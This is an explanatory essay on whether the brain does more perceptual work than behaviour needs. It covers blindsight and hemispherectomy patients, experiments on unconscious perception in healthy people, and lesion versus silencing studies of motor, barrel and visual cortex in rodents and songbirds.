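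Willis and colleagues describe a study that used another method and reached a different answer. It used lesions from published cases of blindsight and data from healthy people to identify which areas the damaged tissue normally communicates with. Only connections with part of the pulvinar predicted who had blindsight. But the patients had taken very different tests, and nobody had measured the connections in their own brains.

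### Vision after losing a hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect most of one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. The patient loses V1 and hMT+ on that side, so any vision that remains in the blind half of the visual field cannot come from a surviving patch of V1 or from hMT+ in that hemisphere.

*Blindsight* (Georgy, 2019) reviews the evidence that some vision remains after the loss of a hemisphere. Two babies who had lost a hemisphere in their first year could look towards conspicuous objects on the blind side. Some people who had a hemisphere removed later in life could detect and locate lights there, including still ones.

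Georgy, Celeghin and colleagues (2016) tested two hemispherectomy patients, DR and SE, in *The superior colliculus is sensitive to gestalt-like stimulus configuration in hemispherectomy patients*. DR had surgery at 17 and SE at 25. Scans showed that both had lost the LGN and pulvinar on the operated side but still had the superior colliculus.

DR and SE pressed a key as soon as black dots appeared on their sighted side. They responded faster if dots appeared on the blind side at the same time. Four dots on the blind side sped them up further if they formed a square, rectangle or diamond, but not if they were scattered at random. The shapes on the two sides were never identical, so the patients weren't just responding to a symmetrical display. Georgy and colleagues concluded that the colliculus produced the effect and could respond to how the dots were arranged.

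Colour provides another test of the colliculus, which receives no direct signals from the cones that respond to blue light. In experiments that Georgy describes, a black-and-white stimulus on the blind side sped up responses after hemispherectomy, but a stimulus that only these cones detect did not. Similarly, grey squares influenced GY's responses and activated his colliculus, while purple squares did not influence his responses and activated it much less.

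These signals probably entered the brain through the colliculus, but it may not have done all the processing. DR and SE each had a healthy hemisphere that could receive the colliculus's output, recognise the arrangement of the dots and prepare the key press. Other people have had the same kind of operation without showing this effect, so a colliculus on the operated side may not be enough to produce it.

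Werth also suggests that after hemispherectomy, unusual new connections might carry signals from the blind side to the healthy hemisphere, which would then represent both halves of the visual field. Werth tested one patient, operated on at the age of 11, who could detect and locate spots of light on the blind side and reported *seeing* them. If the healthy hemisphere can take over like this, vision after hemispherectomy reflects the brain's ability to reorganise and is poor evidence of how little of the brain vision normally needs.

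The brains of DR and SE may also have begun to reorganise long before surgery. Both patients had weakness on the left side of the body from birth, a sign of early brain damage. Age at injury probably explains some of the disagreement with the Oxford studies, whose patients were all injured as adults. *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* suggests that the colliculus is critical for detecting motion after damage at birth or in early childhood, and the LGN after damage in adulthood. The difference between monkeys that lost a hemisphere in infancy and those that lost one as adults fits this pattern.

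### Spared or strengthened?

Nearly all these studies scanned patients months or years after the injury. If people with blindsight have a healthy path from the LGN to hMT+, the path may have survived unharmed, or it may have grown stronger because they kept using it. Comparing patients at one point in time can't distinguish these possibilities.

GY's scans show paths from the LGN on each side of the brain to hMT+ on the other. Georgy describes these crossing paths as absent in people without brain damage. Ajina and colleagues say that most of the comparison group had them too, but that GY had many more traced lines. The number of traced lines is a poor guide to the number of working fibres. One patient without blindsight had almost ten times as many lines on the damaged side as on the intact side, although they ran through badly damaged tissue. GY may have grown new connections after his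 accident at age eight, but the number of lines doesn't establish that he did.

The Oxford team found no sign of such growth in people injured as adults. However, diffusion MRI would miss many changes that could make a connection more effective. For example, synapses in hMT+ could become more sensitive to a weak signal without any visible change in the fibres that deliver it.

There is some direct evidence that the path can change. Willis and colleagues cite a study in which practice at judging motion improved the condition of the white matter between the LGN and hMT+. Practice can also affect awareness. In *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, patients reported being aware of the stimuli more often after six months of training, though still on fewer than half of the trials. If patients were scanned only after training, the state of their white matter could be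 mistaken for the cause of their residual vision when it was partly the result of using that vision.

The best way to separate the two would be to scan people before planned surgery on the visual cortex, soon afterwards, and again months later.

### More activity for the same score

The comparisons so far concern which parts of the brain a patient needs. A scan of GY is more relevant to whether the brain does extra work during a task. Navindra Persaud and colleagues scanned him during the test with bars matched for difficulty, in which he had to say whether the horizontal bars were on top. He was equally accurate on both sides.

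His brain was much more active when the bars were on the sighted side. Discover reports extra activity across the occipital, parietal and frontal lobes, while only a tiny spot in the amygdala responded more to bars on the blind side. The extra activity looks like surplus work, because it didn't make his answers more accurate.

Stronger light can't explain the extra activity on the sighted side, since the bars there were fainter. But a fainter picture can still produce a stronger signal in the cortex. GY's left hemisphere had lost its main source of visual input, so some of the extra activity may just reflect the normal route delivering more signal. Discover makes this objection too.

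A stronger signal to the cortex from the sighted side would not necessarily have made GY more accurate there, because accuracy depends on how large the signal is compared with the noise. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco give an example in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*. Suppose an observer has to tell stimulus A from stimulus B. A produces an average internal signal of −1 and B an average of +1, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "B" if the signal is above zero and feels confident if it is below −2 or above 2.

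Doubling every signal value gives averages of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The averages are still two standard deviations apart, so d′ is still 2 and the observer is still right 84% of the time. But the share of confident answers rises from about 16% to 52%, because the signal passes the same cut-offs more often.

In experiments with moving dots, people became more confident but no more accurate when researchers showed more dots and kept the same proportion moving together. GY's sighted side could similarly have produced a larger signal with more noise, and therefore more brain activity at the same score.

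The extra activity may also have helped GY judge his own accuracy, which the score didn't measure. His confidence distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones better on the sighted side than on the blind side. Outside the laboratory, a person who knows they are likely to be wrong can look again before acting. Morales and colleagues cite a study in which people with damage at the front of the brain judged their own accuracy unusually badly, even when they did the visual task as well as others. This makes it more plausible that the frontal activity in GY's scan had a use, though it doesn't show that the same areas were doing the same job in him.

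Differences in what GY could report are harder to remove. Morales and colleagues point out that answering the same questions on both sides should take similar effort. But GY was aware of the stimuli much more often on the sighted side, so he had far more to report there. Some of the extra activity may have come from noticing the bars, holding them in memory or thinking about what they looked like.

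Comparing aware and unaware trials within the blind field would help, because the damage is the same for both. Georgy describes an earlier scan of GY that made this comparison. When GY was unaware of the stimuli, activity shifted from the cortex towards deeper structures, especially the superior colliculus. But the experimenters had to change the stimuli to make him unaware of them, so awareness still wasn't the only difference.

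## Experiments on people with intact brains

The brains of blindsight patients may have changed since the injury, so their good guesses could result from recovery. If healthy people can also guess correctly about things they don't see, the ability is more likely to be part of normal vision. Many psychologists expect that it is. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) reports an informal survey of researchers in which 94% believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think anyone had demonstrated it convincingly.

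### Masking and magnetic pulses

Psychologists usually hide a picture from healthy volunteers by masking it. They flash the picture, the target, for a few hundredths of a second and show another image, the mask, just afterwards. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes two versions. In pattern masking, the mask covers the target. In metacontrast masking, it fits closely around the target without overlapping it, like a ring around a disc. People see the target easily when both appear together, and have the most difficulty when the mask follows about a tenth of a second later.

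According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, in recordings from single neurons in monkeys, a mask weakens or cuts short the later activity that a picture causes but has little effect on the first wave of signals through the visual system. That first wave might carry enough information for a correct guess about the masked picture.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is closer to a temporary lesion than masking is. A coil held against the back of the volunteer's head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disrupts activity in the cortex beneath it. In principle, this could reveal what the routes around V1 can do before the brain has had time to adapt. However, the pulse disturbs V1 only for a moment, and it may arrive after the first signals have passed through. Masking leaves V1 working throughout. Good guesses under either method are therefore weak evidence that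 guessing didn't need V1. Both methods are more useful for testing whether a signal can guide a choice without awareness.

### Early claims of blindsight in healthy people

In 1995 Kolb and Braun reported producing blindsight in people with normal vision. They made one patch of a texture differ from its surroundings, then hid the difference by adding a second texture, such as one moving in the opposite direction. People could reliably say where the odd patch was, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

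Morgan and colleagues (1997) and Robichaud and Stelmach (2003) reported problems replicating the result, as Peters, Kentridge and colleagues note in *Does unconscious perception really exist?* (2017). Peters and Lau suggest that the original volunteers may have struggled with the confidence scale. A scale with many steps is hard to use consistently, and people who are only vaguely aware of something may choose ratings almost at random. Their confidence would then not track their accuracy even if they had faintly seen the patch.

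Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*, list two 2005 studies that used TMS to simulate blindsight. Boyer, Harrison and Ro reported that volunteers processed the orientation and colour of things they were not aware of, and Jolij and Lamme reported a similar effect for emotional expressions. Peters and Lau mention a later argument that the orientation and colour result is contaminated by response bias, which is also a problem with patients' reports.

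In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Lau and Passingham looked for two conditions in which people were equally accurate but not equally aware. A square or a diamond appeared, followed by a metacontrast mask. Volunteers named the shape, then said whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about equally accurate whether the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but they reported seeing it less often at 33 milliseconds. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight" and compared brain activity between the two conditions.

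Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, found the same pattern in 30 students, but noticed that the two conditions looked quite different. At the short delay, the target and the mask merge into one image, and four small black triangles left between them reveal the shape. At the long delay, people see the shape itself. Someone who works out the answer from the triangles might well call it a guess.

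To test this, they replaced the shapes with two short columns of dots. The 22 volunteers had to say which column was missing a dot, using the same clue at every delay. Accuracy was equal at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and again at 56 and 112. Within each pair of delays, the volunteers also said "seen" about equally often. The instructions for another 11 volunteers differed only slightly, telling them to answer "seen" if they *thought* they saw the target. They said "seen" much more often than the previous group but were no more accurate.

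In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance with an unbiased forced-choice test. Foley and Kentridge think such results make healthy people look less like blindsight patients, and that this suggests something unusual is happening in the patients' brains.

### Betting on a guess

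Peters and Lau designed their experiment to avoid questions such as "Did you see it?", because the answer depends on the person's criterion for saying yes. Nine people with normal vision each completed 2,600 trials. Each trial had two intervals. In one, a striped patch tilted 45 degrees to the left or right appeared for about a thirtieth of a second, with three masks before it and three after. The other interval contained only the masks.

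The volunteers had to report a tilt for both intervals and bet on the answer they felt more confident about. They believed that both intervals contained a patch and that one might be harder to judge. They earned a point for each correct tilt and another if the answer they bet on was correct.

Someone with blindsight for these patches would judge the tilt better than chance but bet on the blank interval as often as on the real one, because judging a patch would feel no different from guessing when there was none. Peters and Lau varied the contrast of the patch so that accuracy ranged from chance to near perfect. They found that whenever people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the real interval more often than on the blank one.

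When participants were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the interval with the patch only 69% of the time. This gap looks like a small loss of awareness, so Peters and Lau calculated how often a perfect observer would bet on that interval.

For each interval, their model observer receives two numbers, one for the evidence of a left tilt and one for a right tilt. In a blank interval, both vary at random around zero. A left-tilted patch raises the average of the first number, by an amount that depends on contrast, and leaves the second alone. The observer doesn't know the contrast, so it averages over all the possible values to find the probability of each tilt. It picks the more probable tilt and treats that probability as its confidence. To place the bet, it calculates

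D = log(confidence in the patch interval ÷ confidence in the blank interval)

and bets on the patch if D is above zero.

Random noise sometimes makes a blank look strongly tilted to the model observer, which may then bet on the blank even though it judged the real patch correctly. Noise in either interval can spoil the bet, but only noise in the patch's interval can spoil the judgement of the patch. The model observer's bets were therefore less accurate than its judgements, by a similar amount to the volunteers', although it had full access to its own evidence.

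Peters and Lau then made the model partly "unaware" by adding random noise to D, which makes the bets less accurate without affecting the judgements of tilt. The fit got slightly worse. The model explained 56.5% of the variation in the volunteers' answers with no extra noise, 56.3% with the smallest amount and 53.9% with the largest. For three of the 12 sets of data (three people took part twice), a little noise improved the fit. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large gap between what people can judge and what they have access to, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

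People might also have based their bets on a feeling that wasn't visual. In a control experiment, Peters and Lau asked them which interval looked more *visible* and got much the same results.

Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, agrees with their conclusion but doubts that the bets measured confidence. The volunteers may have bet on the interval in which they detected something. Earlier experiments had found that people can usually detect a faint pattern about as soon as they can identify it. If the bets measured only detection, the result confirms something psychologists already knew and gives no new reason to doubt unconscious perception.

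### Hiding a single feature

A related objection is that people may see that *something* is there without seeing its tilt. They would then bet on the correct interval even if the information about tilt were unconscious. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (Amerio, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Rajananda and colleagues dealt with this by putting a stimulus in both intervals and the relevant feature in only one. They used an emotional face and a neutral face, and found no unconscious perception. Elosegi and colleagues did find unconscious perception when they showed people streams of pictures and asked them to judge whether living or non-living things predominated.

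Amerio and colleagues applied the method to a much simpler stimulus, two short vertical lines, one above the other. In one interval the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one (a vernier offset), and in the other the lines were aligned. Volunteers chose left or right for each interval and then said in which one the offset was more visible. Some trials used a mask, and others used a display that could show the lines without a mask for as little as 0.98 milliseconds.

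At that duration, the 11 people in the main analysis judged the direction correctly on 55.1% of trials but picked the correct interval on only 46.8%. Peters and Lau had looked for this pattern and not found it. The table gives results for the hardest conditions and splits direction accuracy by whether people had picked the interval with the real offset.

| Condition | Picked the correct interval | Direction correct when they did | Direction correct when they didn't |
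|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, 0.98 ms | 46.8% | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| No mask, 1.15 ms | 47.9% | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Mask after 16.7 ms | 50.8% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Mask after 33.3 ms | 53.9% | 70.8% | 57.8% |

If people had no access at all to the offset, their accuracy about its direction should not depend on which interval they picked. It clearly did at 1.15 milliseconds. The evidence for a difference at 0.98 milliseconds was weak, and the data for the shortest masking delay were inconclusive.

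The score of 46.8% is also oddly low. Its standard error was only 0.9 percentage points, so it is further below 50% than one would expect from guessing. If participants tended to pick the wrong interval, some information about the offset must have been affecting their choice. The statistical test could not reveal this because it only compared chance with better-than-chance performance. However, Amerio and colleagues tested 14 levels of difficulty, so one unusually low score could be luck.

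Amerio and colleagues also fitted seven model observers to the answers. Adding noise to the models' choice of interval made them slightly better at predicting new data, and the hardest conditions needed much more noise than the easiest ones. This suggests that people lose some access to the information when a stimulus is barely visible. But the improvement was tiny for the best models, and Amerio and colleagues conclude that they found indications of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence.

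*New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other recent attempts. In one, Micher and colleagues showed people a masked picture, called a prime, just before a target they had to respond to. Primes that people rated invisible affected only their faster responses, at around 550 milliseconds, whereas visible primes also affected slower ones, at around 700. This difference in kind is harder to attribute to cautious reporting than a difference in scores would be. But Jimenez and colleagues point out that the "invisible" primes may just have produced a weaker signal, for instance because attention had wandered, and that its effect may have faded by the time of the slower responses.

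Pournaghdali and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how well people could judge facial expressions at different levels of awareness. They concluded that people did better than chance even when awareness was unlikely. Jimenez and colleagues warn that the model may have been fitting noise, because it has many parameters and one experiment had few trials on which people reported awareness. They also describe their own 2025 experiment, in which forced-choice answers and reports of awareness gave similar values once they converted both to d′, a measure of sensitivity.

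In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026), volunteers watched a stream of lines and judged which way it was offset. When a single pair of lines had an offset, volunteers were right about 70% of the time, wherever in the stream it occurred. When the stream contained two opposite offsets, they cancelled out and accuracy fell to 47%. People do not consciously see the individual elements of such a stream, yet each offset affected the volunteers' answers.

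This is quite good evidence that healthy brains combine details that people can't see separately. But the experiment is not much like blindsight, because the volunteers were judging a stream they could see. The details may reach awareness only as part of the combined result.

### Information the choice does not use

In blindsight, information about the stimulus influences the patient's choices. Some brain-imaging experiments look for the opposite case, in which the brain contains information about a picture but the person's choices do not reflect it. In a method called decoding, researchers train a computer program to tell from patterns of brain activity which kind of picture someone was shown. They then check whether the program works when the person can only guess.

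*The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021) used pictures of faces and houses, each shown for 16.7 milliseconds with masks before and after. On every trial, volunteers said whether the picture was a face or a house and whether it was visible. They were told to answer "invisible" only if they had absolutely no idea which it was.

On half of the trials, the experimenters adjusted the contrast of the mask after each answer so that the volunteers would call about half of the pictures invisible. On the other half, they set the contrast either low enough to leave the picture clearly visible or high enough that the volunteers chose no better than chance.

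Brain activity still distinguished faces from houses when volunteers' choices were no better than chance. Jimenez and colleagues report that this information was about equally strong in early visual areas and in later ones that specialise in objects. When volunteers merely *said* they saw nothing, it was stronger in the later areas. Mask strength also differed between the two conditions, so the difference in brain activity may have little to do with how one defines "invisible". Jimenez and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mei and colleagues that used activity in the visual cortex and in parietal and frontal areas to decode whether unseen pictures showed living things.

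These results come closer than blindsight does to showing that the brain carries information it doesn't use. However, a program that separates face trials from house trials may be detecting simple differences in outline rather than anything the brain itself treats as a face. It is also hard to show that someone is purely guessing. A person who is right 52% of the time will usually look like a guesser in a session of 400 trials, because chance alone moves the score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Each answer would still carry about a thousandth of a bit of information.

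Information that fails to guide one choice may still affect another. Robert Kentridge, writing with Peters and colleagues, describes experiments in which a coloured ring masked a coloured disc. People judged the ring's colour more quickly when the disc matched it, even if they hadn't seen the disc. An experimenter who asked only about the disc might conclude that the brain held information about the disc's colour for no purpose.

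The brain still needs the machinery that produces a masked signal, even if nothing later uses that signal. The first wave of activity begins before the mask has had any effect, when the brain cannot yet detect that another image will interrupt. If the visual system delayed processing until it could, it would recognise everything else more slowly. Fast recognition may therefore require some processing that goes unused.

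### Which view should be the default?

The results from healthy people can be interpreted in two ways. Phillips explains them as he explains blindsight, by a single conscious signal that people report cautiously. The philosophers Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos argued in 2019 that Peters and Lau's volunteers could have perceived the patches unconsciously. On their account, this perception produced a conscious hunch that something was there, which guided the bets. When asked which interval looked more visible, the volunteers may have mistaken the hunch for sight.

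Phillips accepts that this explanation is coherent but sees no reason to prefer it. It needs an unconscious perception, a hunch and a mistake about the hunch to explain what a single conscious signal could explain. The simpler view also works for many other tasks and groups of people, so he argues that it should be the default and that believers in unconscious perception must provide evidence against it.

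Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, reply that their view is no more complicated than Phillips's. It requires only one perceptual process, which only sometimes becomes conscious, while Phillips has to add a response criterion. They also consider simplicity a weak guide, since quantum mechanics is far more complex than Newton's physics. Unconscious perception appears in standard textbooks, and they think a hypothesis scientists have good reason to take seriously carries no special burden of proof. If both views fit the data equally well, they argue, researchers should wait for better data.

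They are right that calling a view the default adds nothing to the evidence for it, but their answer about simplicity is only partly convincing. Even if perception is a single process, the hunch is an extra step, and the betting experiment gives no independent reason to believe in that step. Phillips's criterion has more support, because Jannati and Di Lollo found that small changes in wording alter how often people say "seen".

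The two sides also disagree about what ordinary people believe. In one survey, 90% of respondents said that an injured person absorbed in a film still has a pain but doesn't feel it, which suggests that they accept unconscious sensations. Phillips objects that respondents couldn't choose an answer in which the person felt the pain but didn't mind or remember it. Berger and Mylopoulos say that ordinary opinion matters little here, since science often overturns common sense.

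Phillips has a separate objection to cases in which choices are at chance but the stimulus has some other effect, such as speeding up a response. He asks why the perception should be attributed to the *person* rather than only to some process inside them. He cites an experiment in which people could not hold back rapid corrections to their pointing movements, and compares the system responsible to an automatic pilot. Berger and Mylopoulos answer that much skilled action is automatic and still belongs to the person who does it. This dispute doesn't affect whether the brain does more work than behaviour requires, because correcting the hand's movement requires the signal whether or not the perception belongs to the person.

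Berger and Mylopoulos would be more inclined to accept Phillips's view if people reported masked stimuli in a task that was free of bias and ruled out hunches. It is hard to see how to design such a task, because any hunch reliable enough to guide a bet could also guide the answer to any question the experimenter asked about seeing.

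## Removing or silencing other parts of the cortex

Experiments on movement and touch in rats and mice suggest that vision isn't a special case, even though the eyes send signals to so many places besides V1. Researchers trained the animals on a task, removed the part of the cortex that seemed responsible for it, and tested them again, as others had done with V1 in monkeys. Some of the animals kept far more of the ability than people with blindsight keep of their sight.

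### A learned movement without motor cortex

The motor cortex helps control voluntary movement, and most neuroscientists assumed it also produced learned skills. Kawai, Markman and colleagues tested this on rats in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (2015). A rat earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The experimenters accepted a wide range of intervals at first and gradually narrowed it.

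The rats took 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn this, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat developed its own routine for filling the gap, such as scratching the wall, and repeated it almost exactly. After the team destroyed the motor cortex, the rats performed the same routines on their first day back. The lesions significantly affected only one of 11 rats, the senior researcher Ölveczky (2015) reported in *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*.

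Another 11 rats lost their motor cortex before training. They pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed erratic through months of practice and they never mastered the task. Ölveczky proposes that the motor cortex acts as a "tutor" for older circuits beneath the cortex, which can run the routine by themselves once they have learned it.

Two later experiments support this idea. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced the cells that connect rats' motor cortex to the striatum, a deep structure involved in habits. The rats could not learn the skill without these cells, but silencing them after training made no difference. Silencing the cells that run from the thalamus to the striatum did disrupt the learned skill. In *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, Hwang, Dahlen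 and colleagues trained mice for months on a forelimb movement. Silencing the motor cortex impaired the movement in the early and middle stages of training but not in the late stage.

Other skills always depend on the cortex, even once learned. *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014) found that rats trained to make precise joystick movements got worse at them after losing their motor cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that animals trained to reach for a food pellet needed cortical activity to do so.

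Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, found that the need for motor cortex can depend on what else an animal has learned. Six rats with three levers practised a single sequence of three presses until it was automatic. After losing their motor cortex, five were back to normal within days. The exception had been using an unusually contorted posture to reach the levers.

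Another seven rats learned to follow lights showing which lever to press next, and to repeat the sequence from memory. Without motor cortex, their success rate fell to about that of choosing at random among the 12 possible sequences. They had not fully recovered after another month of training, although they could still press a single lever without difficulty.

These seven rats had also practised one fixed sequence in separate sessions. Before surgery they performed it about as well as the first group, but afterwards they lost it too. Two rats can therefore make the same movements equally well even though only one of them needs its motor cortex. Whether a behaviour requires a brain region depends partly on how the animal was trained.

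Mizes and colleagues used an artificial neural network to show how this could happen. One part represents the motor cortex and receives the instructions from the lights. Another represents the striatum and receives only a record of the movements the animal has made so far. If press A always leads to press B, the striatum part can learn to produce B from A, and the motor cortex part contributes less and less. But if A sometimes leads to C, A alone does not determine the next press, and the striatum part fails to take over even the fixed sequence. This explanation depends on the designers' choice to send the instructions only to the motor cortex part. They consider that choice realistic, but the network's success does not establish that rats' brains work the same way.

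### Touch without barrel cortex

Mice and rats explore by sweeping their whiskers over things. Signals from the whiskers go to a part of the touch cortex called the barrel cortex, where each large whisker has its own cluster of cells, or barrel. In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to find a pole in the dark with a single whisker. A mouse held down a lever and was given water if it let go when it felt the pole. On other trials the pole moved out of reach, and letting go brought a time-out.

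The experimenters then removed the barrel cortex that served this whisker in 11 mice. The next day the mice did worse, though still better than chance. In the next session, they were as accurate as before surgery. Their accuracy jumped between the two sessions instead of climbing gradually, so they probably weren't learning the task again. When the experimenters cut off the whisker, accuracy fell to chance, so the mice hadn't switched to another sense. Removing the barrel cortex in the opposite hemisphere as well made no difference, so that hemisphere hadn't taken over either. But eight mice with additional damage to the striatum did not recover.

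Mice could also *learn* this task without the barrel cortex, unlike the rats that lost their motor cortex. Five of 14 mice with lesions failed to learn it, compared with six of 17 intact mice, and the others in both groups learned at similar rates. Because the mice didn't need the barrel cortex to learn or perform the task, this is among the best evidence that a region can be surplus to a behaviour.

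The behaviour was very simple, though. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* describes much smaller lesions of one or two barrels, or about 10,000 neurons. Mice with these lesions could still report whether an object was present, but became permanently worse at telling where it was. The surviving barrel cortex did not make up for the loss, so there seems to be little redundancy between barrels for this task.

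Results from other touch tasks vary. Rats in *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex* had to feel for a platform across a gap before jumping. A week after they lost the barrel cortex on one side, the widest gap they would cross when they had to use the affected whiskers was 3 to 4 cm narrower than before. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* reports that mice needed an intact barrel cortex to judge the width of an opening normally and to learn the task at the usual speed.

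Patients with blindsight show a similar difference, since many can detect or locate something in the blind field but few can do much more with it. But more sophisticated abilities can also survive the loss of sensory cortex. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice*, mice running in complete darkness used their whiskers to judge how to step over obstacles, and barrel cortex lesions barely affected their performance. Clearing an obstacle at speed takes considerable skill, but mice do it all the time, and it may rely on circuits much older than the cortex.

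### When silencing a region ruins a choice

Experiments on V1 in rodents often suggest the opposite. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* describes mice that had to slow down for one striped pattern and keep running for another. The mice carried a gene that let the experimenters silence V1 with blue light within milliseconds, a technique called optogenetics. On trials with the light on, three mice were right only 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They either ran past both patterns or slowed down for both. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence from Petruno, Clark and Reinagel that rats need V1 to tell apart images, orientations and directions of motion.

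Telling two patterns apart is harder than noticing a pole, which could explain some of the contrast with Hong's mice. But silencing a region for a few seconds also differs from removing it, and Hong and colleagues did both to the barrel cortex. When they silenced it with light on randomly chosen trials, the mice found the pole less often. The mice also swept their whiskers less vigorously and so touched the pole less, which explains some of the drop in performance. A researcher with only the silencing results would probably have concluded that mice need the barrel cortex for this task.

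*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared silencing parts of the brain with destroying them, in rats and songbirds. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began with an accident. When the team injected the motor cortex of trained rats with a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, the rats could no longer press a lever in the right pattern. One injection damaged a rat's brain, so Ölveczky decided to destroy that part of the motor cortex completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

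Further experiments on zebra finches suggested why. Male finches learn a courtship song and can still sing it after losing a small brain region called Nif. But suddenly silencing Nif severely impaired the song. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region the birds need for singing, and silencing Nif disrupted activity there. After a permanent lesion to Nif, both HVC activity and the song returned to normal within days.

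A region can seem essential without supplying any useful information. Suppose region A sends region B a constant input of 6 units, whether or not there is a stimulus. B's neurons have adjusted to this input and produce the right response whenever their total input exceeds 10. A stimulus adds 5 units through another route, bringing the total to 11, so B responds. If an experimenter silences A, the total drops to 5 and B stops responding. Over the next few days, B's neurons become more sensitive, so that an input of 4 is enough, and the behaviour returns.

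Neuroscientists call A's role "permissive" in such a case, and "instructive" if A supplies information that the animal uses. Real effects may be messier than in the example. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one patch of cortex had mixed effects on neurons further away.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the other direction. If another region takes over a job within a week, an animal tested after a month will seem never to have needed the lost region. To test whether this had happened with the barrel cortex, Hong's team gave eight mice three days of rest after surgery. These mice were still impaired in their first session and then recovered, so time alone had not restored the ability and they had to try the task again. That makes a purely automatic adjustment, like the one in the example, less likely, but it is hard to tell whether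 the mice were switching to a different source of information or steadying a circuit they had been using all along.

### Switching V1 off, on and off again

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They trained mice to lick when they saw a faint striped patch, and measured the lowest contrast the mice could reliably detect. Removing V1 made seven mice much worse at this at first, but they recovered most of the loss over the next week or so.

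In 13 other mice, the experimenters used light to silence V1 on a third of trials for six days, and the mice did badly on those trials. They then silenced V1 throughout every session for another six days, and the mice's performance largely recovered. When they went back to silencing V1 on only a third of trials, the mice again did badly on those trials. This should not have happened if the mice had permanently learned to do without V1, or if other regions had adjusted to its absence.

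Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use information from V1 for this task, can switch to another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough, and switch back as soon as it returns. On this account, V1 and the other source are degenerate, meaning that either can support the behaviour. The mice still use V1 by default, so its normal work is not surplus just because they can do the task without it after a lesion.

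The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The continuous light reduced activity in V1 by about 76% in test recordings, so the mice may have learned to use what remained. This is less worrying because the mice with V1 removed also recovered. The published text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether the mice had significantly improved by the first full day of continuous silencing. Each return to brief silencing also brought back the sudden changes that Otchy and colleagues warned about. Quintana's team checked that the mice did not start each session of continuous silencing badly and then improve, but they compared whole fifths of a session, which could miss an adjustment lasting a few minutes.

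The table compares sudden and permanent loss for the same region and behaviour.

| Region and behaviour | Sudden silencing | Permanent loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat motor cortex, learned lever presses | Badly disrupted | Skill returns without practice | Otchy and colleagues |
| Finch Nif, courtship song | Badly disrupted | Song returns within days | Otchy and colleagues |
| Mouse barrel cortex, detecting a pole | Worse, but above chance | Normal by the second session | Hong and colleagues |
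| Mouse V1, detecting faint stripes | Badly disrupted | Substantial but incomplete recovery | Quintana and colleagues |

Animals can recover more after a lesion than after silencing, even when the same amount of time has passed. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but not after the same number of hours with it silenced. Injury may set off repair processes that silencing doesn't. This makes blindsight especially hard to interpret, because almost everyone who has it has a permanent brain injury.

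### Signals in many regions, effects from few

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among 12 laboratories, trained mice on one standard visual task and recorded from neurons throughout the brain. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* reports recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. According to *BrainWideBench*, the mice responded to striped patches that varied in contrast and position, and the experimenters also changed where a patch was likely to appear. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report signals related to the task in many regions.

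Silencing experiments often find that a task depends on far fewer regions than are active during it. Mizes and colleagues describe a study in which mice could perform a simple navigation task without much of their cortex. If most of the brain is active during a task but only a few parts affect the animal's choices, the activity in the other parts looks surplus.

That comparison is weaker than it seems. The navigation task differed from the one used for the brain-wide recordings, which also covered many regions outside the cortex. Several cortical areas were essential for the same simple task in mice that had previously learned a harder one. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task depends on mouse secondary visual areas* found that mice needed visual areas beyond V1 even to notice a change in contrast.

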